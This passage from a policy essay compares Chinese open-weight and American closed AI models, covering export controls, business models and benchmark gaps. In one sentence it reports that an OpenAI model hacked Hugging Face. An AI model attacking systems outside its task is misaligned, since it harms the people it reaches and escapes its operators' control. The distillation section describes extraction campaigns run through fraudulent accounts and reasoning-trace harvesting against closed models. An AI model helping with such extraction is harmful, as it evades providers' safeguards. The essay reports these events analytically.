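Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that there are more than enough reasons for openness, so it should last even if one of them weakens. But individual labs may stop releasing weights even if the practice continues in China as a whole. Alibaba's releases can bring customers to its cloud, while Moonshot has to rely mainly on the reputation and future customers it gains from publishing. Moonshot could lose that incentive if it became well known enough to sell all the capacity it had, even if Alibaba's cloud kept benefiting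 from open models.

### The two loops

Luong describes the benefits to China as two feedback loops. In the digital loop, developers download and adapt open models, other labs build on the results, and the better models attract more users. In the physical loop, cheap models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data that no one could collect from the web. Companies use the data to improve the models, which can then do more in the factories.

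There is good evidence for the early steps of the digital loop. Luong documents downloads, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, and gives examples of one company building on another's work. ByteDance made a video-captioning model from one of Alibaba's, and in late 2025 ByteDance's model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But Luong only infers that this activity feeds back into the next official models, and Yang's and Lambert's remarks count against that. Labs do learn from each other, but this depends much more on a few other labs publishing good work than on how many people download it.

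Luong's example of the physical loop is one factory in Guangdong, where high-definition cameras supplied data to an AI quality-inspection system. The system reduced equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. The example shows that factory data can be useful to the factory, but Luong does not show that the system used an open-weight model, or that the data reached a lab and improved a model that others could use.

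There are reasons to doubt that much of this data reaches the developers. A factory that runs a model on its own machines has no need to share its data with the developer. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". The government has tried to fix this by founding a National Data Administration in 2023 and letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong's strongest argument is that many industrial tasks need only a small model, which a company can fine-tune on its own data without advanced chips. In that case the loop can run inside a single company. Chinese manufacturing would benefit, but DeepSeek and Moonshot would have no more reason to release their weights than before.

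Kotasthane and colleagues cite Luong's paper as evidence that China's openness is a deliberate doctrine, but Luong calls it an open question whether China chose this approach or adopted it out of necessity.

### Whether export controls pushed China towards openness

The number of Chinese open models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, according to Luong. American chip controls began to take effect in October 2022, but ChatGPT appeared the following month and led developers around the world to rush to build language models. The number of American open models also rose, from 213 to 622, so the timing alone is weak evidence that chip controls caused the Chinese increase.

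Jin and colleagues tested whether US chip controls drew Chinese developers to open AI, using data from GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies developers usually make when they want to work on someone else's project, in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, their extension in October 2023 and a further revision in December 2024. They compared AI projects with other projects, and activity in China with activity in the United States. If the controls had this effect, forks of AI projects should have risen more in China than in the United States, and the gap should have been wider than for other software.

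Forks per AI project rose by 0.143 a week in China and by 0.012 in the United States. The difference is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects, and it was largest around the time of the export controls. Chinese researchers also published more than American researchers on getting by with less computing power, for example by compressing models. This result is based on the number of papers, not their share of the total, so some of it may reflect the general growth of Chinese AI research.

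Jin and colleagues had no direct record of where the developers were, so they assigned every fork up to hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub keeps time in UTC, and if they used those hours, the "Chinese" period includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Other events may also have affected the counts. For example, DeepSeek published its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 revision, which could have caused a surge in forks by itself.

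Even with perfect location data, forks would measure what developers did with code that was already public, not why Alibaba or Moonshot decided to publish a model. Jin and colleagues report an association and do not claim causation. Their results fit the idea that the controls made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, but it remains unknown whether the controls made labs more willing to release such models.

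### Whether the releases can last

Chinese labs earn almost nothing when other companies host their models, as Dina (2026) notes in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*. Goldman Sachs expects that they could start charging cloud platforms for this, which it calls "paid weights". Moonshot has already begun, and Alibaba reportedly planned something similar for Qwen3.8-Max. The separate agreement in K3's licence applies to hosts that take in more than $20 million over twelve months, and 吕 reports that Moonshot can ask for up to 30 per cent of revenue. Small users can still download such models for free, but the largest hosts, which do the most to spread a model, have to pay.

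Income from abroad may also grow. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* expects the spread of open models to shift revenue away from closed American labs. More revenue could help pay for further releases, but it also means a lab forgoes more income by giving a model away, and a listed company such as MiniMax has to justify that to its shareholders. Alibaba, which has the clearest commercial reason to release weights, withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November.

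Beijing may restrict releases as well. In the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both open and closed models, though any limits might apply only to future models. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release, or restriction to domestic use, for the most sensitive.

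Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. A model that made serious cyberattacks on China easier would be a more likely trigger. In his July speech, Xi encouraged open source but also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance the two goals.

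Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions on open weights from late 2028. By then, they think, a handful of large companies will dominate the Chinese market, foreign developers will depend on Chinese clouds, and labs elsewhere will publish enough good models to keep prices low without Chinese ones. Chinese labs might delay the weights by six months, require licences to use the strongest models abroad, or leave some abilities out of the downloadable versions. Some of this has already happened for commercial reasons. Moonshot waited eleven days to publish K3's weights, and Alibaba left image input out of the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max. The 2028 forecast therefore looks late for restrictions by the companies themselves, though it could still be right for restrictions by the state.

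The most immediate threat is to the supply of new models. Chinese labs had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which avoided the need to import them. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for such access on a large scale. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all its overseas computing power, the time between major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

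Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It was delayed partly because American labs have become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The chip rule could delay it further, into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 can match models three or four times as large.

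Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect a short-term squeeze that will give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. In the meantime, the rule leaves the labs with fewer chips for inference, which gives them more reason to let others host their models. But a lab that can finish only one major model a year has to earn more from it, and may be less willing to give it away.

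## Why American labs keep their best models closed

A lab that has to earn back the cost of each model has good reason to keep the weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so with their best models for years. They sell subscriptions and API access, and neither owns a search engine or a large cloud business that free models could support. The case for staying closed has five premises:

1. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal.
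2. A developer can recover that cost only if nobody else can sell the same model.
3. Buyers pay much more for the best model than for one that is nearly as good.
4. A developer that controls the model, the tools around it and the servers can improve them faster.
5. A developer can monitor a model on its own servers, and withdraw it if necessary.

### Recovering the cost of training

American frontier labs invest billions of dollars in computing power for training, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) contrasts this with open-source software, which depends mostly on programmers giving their time. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, asks who will pay for the hardware and energy that open models need.

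The Takshashila paper estimated that a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million to train. Chinese labs publish their weights anyway, so a high cost doesn't force a lab to keep its models closed. But labs still have to fund the training, and OpenAI and Anthropic rely on revenue from customers and on investors who expect that revenue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab spends $1 billion on a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run. If it charges $10, it earns $8 per million tokens and breaks even after selling 125 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, a hosting company that paid nothing for development can sell the same model for $3. The lab has to match that price, so even if it keeps every customer, it earns only $1 per million tokens and has to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to break even.

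Moonshot is trying a middle way with Kimi K3, publishing the weights but charging the largest hosts for using them. In the example, a host that sold at $3 per million tokens and gave the lab 30 per cent of its revenue would pay it 90 cents, about a ninth of what the lab earned as the only seller.

Keeping a model's weights private stops other companies from selling it, but doesn't guarantee a profit, because they can still sell similar models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other, and a price war among the large companies has already pushed down the price of closed models.

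### Whether buyers pay for the best

Lambert's argument in Interconnects starts with coding agents, which use a model to write and run code and can do many other kinds of office work that way. Many people changed how they worked in early 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released Codex 5.2. Lambert thinks they did so because they got more done. Lambert, who would pay $2,000 a month, also thinks people who rely on such tools will always pay for the best one.

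The sums are plausible for well-paid work. If a programmer costs an employer $15,000 a month and the best agent lets them do 10 per cent more work than the second-best agent would, the difference is worth $1,500 a month. Lambert doesn't expect this advantage to disappear if models reach a ceiling on benchmarks, because the labs could then compete on speed or on how much work a model does per watt.

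This would also change what the labs sell. Lambert expects them to offer their best models through the API later than in their own products. That would save scarce computing power for the most profitable uses and keep the models away from competitors who want to copy them. The API business would decline, and OpenAI and Anthropic would resemble a mix of Apple and Microsoft. The two labs would each be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years.

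But Lambert is a heavy user, and what one researcher would pay is weak evidence of what a company will pay for thousands of employees. Lambert concedes that many companies are probably pushing agents on people who get little from them, and that investors are subsidising token prices. Current spending is therefore a poor measure of lasting demand. The premise is also much weaker for routine jobs. An insurer that only needs claim files summarised correctly gains nothing from a model that can also write claims software.

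### Integration and control

Customers use a model as part of a system that also includes a harness (the software that gives the model tools and passes it the results), the tools and the servers. Lambert thinks closed labs gain a lot from designing the model and the rest of the system together, while the developer of an open-weight model has to make it work in many different settings.

This is a good reason to run a service, but a weaker reason to withhold the weights. Moonshot also runs its own service for K3. If a lab's advantage came mostly from its tools and servers, it could publish the weights and lose few customers. Integration makes an exclusive model more valuable, but the labs evidently don't think it can replace one. Artzi agrees that loyalty to apps and serving infrastructure could hardly justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

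The premise about control is the easiest to confirm. When Anthropic turned off its strongest models in June 2026, everyone lost access to them. A developer couldn't do that with a model whose weights it had published. When a developer hosts a model, there is also someone to hold responsible. Artzi gives the example of Hugging Face, which turned to OpenAI after one of OpenAI's models hacked it. But the hack also shows that keeping a model on the developer's servers doesn't always prevent harm.

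Artzi takes the security concerns seriously, but thinks the threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations easily explains their opposition to open models. Safety and profit both favour keeping the weights private, so we can't tell from the labs' behaviour which matters more to them. Both labs would probably keep their best models closed even if nobody could misuse them.

### Why the open economy could still be larger

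Lambert expects closed labs to form an oligopoly, much like today's cloud companies, but thinks the businesses around open models will be worth far more in total. Serving an open-weight model takes several companies, such as a developer, a host and a firm that helps with fine-tuning. Customers can replace any of them, so competition keeps prices low and predictable. Such prices should attract companies that want to build their own agents for narrow tasks.

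Such a company would set up a model that does one job well enough and then leave it alone, because replacing it would be expensive. Fine-tuning services such as Tinker, Fireworks and Prime Intellect are making this easier. Lambert admits that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak on tasks unlike those in their training. For this to change, developers of open models would have to build for these specialised uses instead of trying to match Claude and GPT in the rankings.

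Lambert gives no figures for the open economy. If competition pushes prices down to cost, hosts and fine-tuning companies could do a great deal of business without earning enough to pay for the next model. Lambert sees part of this problem and thinks open developers may turn to specialised models because they can no longer afford the rising cost of research. So the forecast could be right about the total even if a few closed labs earn most of the profit. Artzi's question about who pays for training would also remain. One answer is that the closed labs already pay for some of it.

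### How distillation gets around a closed model

The labs can keep their weights secret, but they have to sell their models' output, which other developers can use for distillation. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. The teacher can also score the student's answers, and training then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

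The teacher model's most useful output is often its reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security. Models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained only on summaries.

A student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and its developer still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it. But the teacher's answers are cheap. At $25 per million tokens, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $800,000, less than half a per cent of a $200 million training bill.

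A closed lab earns the most while nobody else has a model as good. Distillation can shorten that period, which weakens the premise about exclusive access. If the developer of the distilled model then publishes its weights, anyone can sell access to it at close to the cost of running it. Just Security calls the result a large-scale subsidy of the world AI market at American developers' expense.

### What the American labs allege

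Nobody disputes that distillation can be legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used method with which labs make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI object to competitors doing it without permission, often through fake accounts. Their main accusations in 2026 were:

- In February, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions and written code to collect its models' output, as Just Security reports.
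- On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them.
- In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to CyberScoop. The campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports.
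- On 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.
- On 30 September, OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of an attempt to extract its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped it.

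The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The methods also differed. In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with unrelated requests. By September, it was accusing Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude, sometimes with sensitive information in them, and training on the replies.

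### What the accused replied

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations as groundless on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It defended distillation as a common and neutral technique but said little about the fake accounts. It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

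Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by the time of their report. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

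The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot distilled older Claude models, or used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training, which can be short. Moonshot may also have had more time than Xian suggested, because Fable 5 had been available before Anthropic switched it off in June.

Other critics questioned whether distillation is theft at all. Shen quotes several AI experts who pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Just Security favours sanctions on the Chinese labs, but admits that whether such output counts as a trade secret is a new legal question. It also raises the objection that American labs trained their own models on text and images scraped from the internet. A breach of the terms of service is easier to prove, if the labs have described the accounts accurately.

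### What is established

The figures come from the American labs' own records. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its accusation against Moonshot, and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. American government agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, which makes the labs' claims somewhat more credible, though the government is not neutral.

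The least certain point is how much the Chinese models gained. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure this, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't show how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI overall. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the gain, because 13 million answers to easy questions may teach a model less than a few thousand good solutions to hard ones.

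Z.ai provides the best sign that distillation matters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the company, which is also known as Zhipu, of distilling American models' cybersecurity skills. Better American defences helped to delay GLM-5.5, which would not have happened if distillation had contributed little. Still, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have published research that other labs use. Distillation probably helps Chinese labs stay close to the frontier, but it doesn't explain all their achievements.

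Much of the American industry also wants to protect the technique. On 24 July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed a joint letter supporting open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they called it common practice to use one model's output to train, improve or test another. They asked policymakers not to confuse this with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, and to deal with such attempts through targeted legal and commercial measures. OpenAI therefore did not contradict itself by signing the letter in July and accusing Moonshot in September. But the letter does not define the limits of legitimate use of a competitor's output, which the two sides dispute.

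In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their models' reasoning. Anthropic later reported that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI reported that the success rate of its own test attacks had fallen from 54 per cent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra. The restrictions also make the models slightly worse products. O'Shei objects that honest customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

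### Why some American companies release weights

American companies that publish weights usually earn their money from something else, or keep a better model to sell.

Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, sells chips. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to buy or rent chips, and Nvidia benefits even if the model is Chinese, as with the Dell server for Kimi K3. Artzi also sees a defensive motive. If a few giant labs did all the training and inference, they could afford to design their own chips, so Nvidia is safer with many smaller customers that can't.

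Jensen Huang, who had publicly defended open models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two weeks of press reports about his relationships, including one with an executive. According to the New York Times, US intelligence believed China had recruited the executive to spy on him. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is in charge until the board finds a successor. Nvidia said the board expects its product plans to continue "without interruption". The company's announcement does not mention open models.

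The commercial reasons for Nemotron haven't changed, so Nvidia will probably keep releasing models. The company may have less influence in the political argument because it has lost its best-known advocate. A new chief executive may also find it harder to speak up for Chinese models, or to justify spending on Nvidia's own free models if chip sales weaken.

Amazon, like Alibaba, rents out computers, so it can earn money whenever a customer runs Ergo on its cloud. It could do the same with other companies' open-weight models, so this doesn't fully explain why Amazon paid to develop its own. Another likely reason is that Amazon doesn't want to depend on Chinese labs or Meta to keep publishing good models.

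OpenAI and Google release the weights of weaker models and keep their strong ones closed. This makes sense if Lambert is right about what people pay for, because a customer who needs GPT-6 or Gemini won't use gpt-oss or Gemma instead. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines wouldn't have bought access to a closed one anyway, and a free American model may keep them from getting used to Qwen. Artzi suspects that some companies that sign letters in favour of openness do so on the advice of their public relations departments.

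Meta has moved furthest from open to closed models. It makes its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving away Llama. That business hasn't changed, so it can't explain why Meta now keeps its strongest model closed. More likely, Meta now sees its best model as an advantage for its own apps and doesn't want to share it with competitors, which is also why Apple never licensed iOS to Samsung.

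## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A closed lab can charge extra for its best model only while nobody can download one as good. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it trailed the best American models by two to eight months, depending on who tested it. The estimates differ partly because the tests differ and partly because people use "gap" to mean several things.

### Three different gaps

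The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares open-weight models with closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compares Chinese models with American ones. The two bodies test much the same models because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

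The gap between Chinese and American models could change independently of the gap between open and closed ones. A better Qwen4-Max, which is Chinese and closed, would narrow the gap between the countries but wouldn't give anyone a better model to download. If Amazon's Ergo, which is American and open-weight, caught up with Claude, the gap between open and closed models would disappear, but China would be no closer to the US. Among open-weight models, China is ahead, since Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most benchmarks.

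Labs also have models that nobody outside can use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published measurements of OpenAI's models, including an internal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the internal model. Most outside comparisons leave out such models, so they understate how far Chinese labs trail the best models American labs have. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them.

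### Months behind and points behind

A lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the date when a closed model first did as well. A score gap is the difference between the scores of the best open-weight and closed models today. The lag can stay the same while the score gap grows.

Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on some index, and the top closed score then rises by 6, 12 and 24 points over three successive six-month periods. Open-weight models follow the same path six months later.

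| Months from start | Closed | Open-weight | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 100 | 6 months | 6 points |
| 12 | 118 | 106 | 6 months | 12 points |
| 18 | 142 | 118 | 6 months | 24 points |

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that calculates lags from Artificial Analysis's index, shows that the best open-weight model in mid-June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By mid-June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

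Measuring the gap in time can also make an open-weight model look closer than it is. The page measures the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high, and closed models improve in jumps. If the best closed score rose from 50 in January to 58 in May, an open-weight model that scored 51 in June would count as one month behind, even though the May model scored 7 points higher.

Something similar may explain a mismatch in figures from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months and the average score gap at 8 points. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI roughly eight months to achieve, twice the estimated lag.

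### The main measurements

Artificial Analysis's index gives some of the shortest lags. By this measure, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis tracks 324 open-weight models, but only 23 of them beat every earlier one when they came out, so a single good release can change the lag a lot.

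Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and 7 points in October 2025, slightly less than in May 2026. Epoch's latest comparison, from October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag was about seven months on another Epoch test, in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. People who run models on home computers wait longer. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

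In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured cyber skills in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. The second was a series of simulated networks for the models to attack. In one of these, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours.

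GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It's also unclear, when a model gets stuck partway through, whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

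CAISI uses a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

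In CAISI's April 2026 test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

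Here are the results for the two models side by side, with the closed model that each one matched.

| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | about 5 months (Opus 4.5) | about 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | over 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) | just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) |
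| CAISI, cyber | – | about 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI, all subjects | about 8 months (GPT-5) | about 6 months (GPT-5.2) |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on AISI's short tasks, which would mean a lag of five to eight months.

In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Expectations were much higher for Kimi K3 in July 2026, when analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to weeks.

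Three days later the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. The institutes also asked K3 to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

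These results show that K3 was well behind in hacking, but not how far behind it was in general. The institutes ran only a few tests, all on cyber skills, and didn't convert the results into months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much depends on which tests go into the average. CAISI's results for V4 Pro vary a great deal from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
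|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in public code | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the first two benchmarks, so their scores can't differ much. An index with many easy tests will therefore show a small gap.

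Of the two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench uses public problems, while CAISI keeps PortBench private. V4 Pro was 7 points behind on SWE-Bench and 34 behind on PortBench. A lab can train its model on problems similar to those in a public test, or accidentally include the test's own questions in the training data, but it can't do either with a test it hasn't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with lags of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

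Secrecy can't fully explain the gaps, because CTF-Archive is public and V4 Pro was 39 points behind on it. Several of the tests with large gaps also require a model to work through many steps or solve problems unlike the usual training exercises. Lambert writes in Interconnects that open-weight models are very far behind on a few such tests, including ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many others. He also finds them less robust in everyday use. For example, they handle long texts worse, and users have to restart agents more often than with Claude or Codex.

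Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with models about two months older, while CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it did much worse than even Opus 4.6. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot's K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot picked those benchmarks, though the results may be accurate.

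Distillation may have made K3's results uneven, and The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason for the model's weak cyber scores. American labs try to stop their models from giving detailed help with attacks, so if Moonshot did use distillation, K3 would have had few good examples of hacking to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation, and K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot spent little effort on it.

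Scores also depend on the tools, instructions and number of tokens that a model gets during the test. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. That drop is larger than most of the gaps between leading models on those tests. CAISI allowed about a million tokens per task on PortBench, while AISI allowed up to 100 million for each attempt at "The Last Ones". AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

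Larger budgets don't always change the ranking. When AISI raised the token limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. Limiting spending instead of tokens would help the cheaper models. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 with V4 Pro. More attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, as K3 did, but not when it always gets stuck at the same step.

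The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the capability tests, so ordinary customers may get less help with cyber tasks from a closed model than its scores suggest.

Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in 2026. The lag is often shorter on well-known public tests, and eight months is a better guide for long or unfamiliar work.

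### Whether the gap will close or widen

The recent figures differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025, and CAISI found a shorter one for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag on its general index widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber skills that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

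#### Chips and shared methods

The simplest reason to expect a wider gap is that American chip rules leave Chinese labs with less computing power for training and experiments. A lab with fewer chips can also gain less from other labs' research, even if it reads the same papers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training methods that work better the more computing power a lab uses. In one invented example, a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient.

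Shared publications still help Chinese labs catch up, but better methods may contribute less to progress than better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

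Labs publish their methods more readily than their data. If Patel and Han's result also holds for the largest models, publishing methods will not be enough to close the gap. Distillation is one way around this, because a strong model's answers are good training data.

#### How fast the frontier is moving

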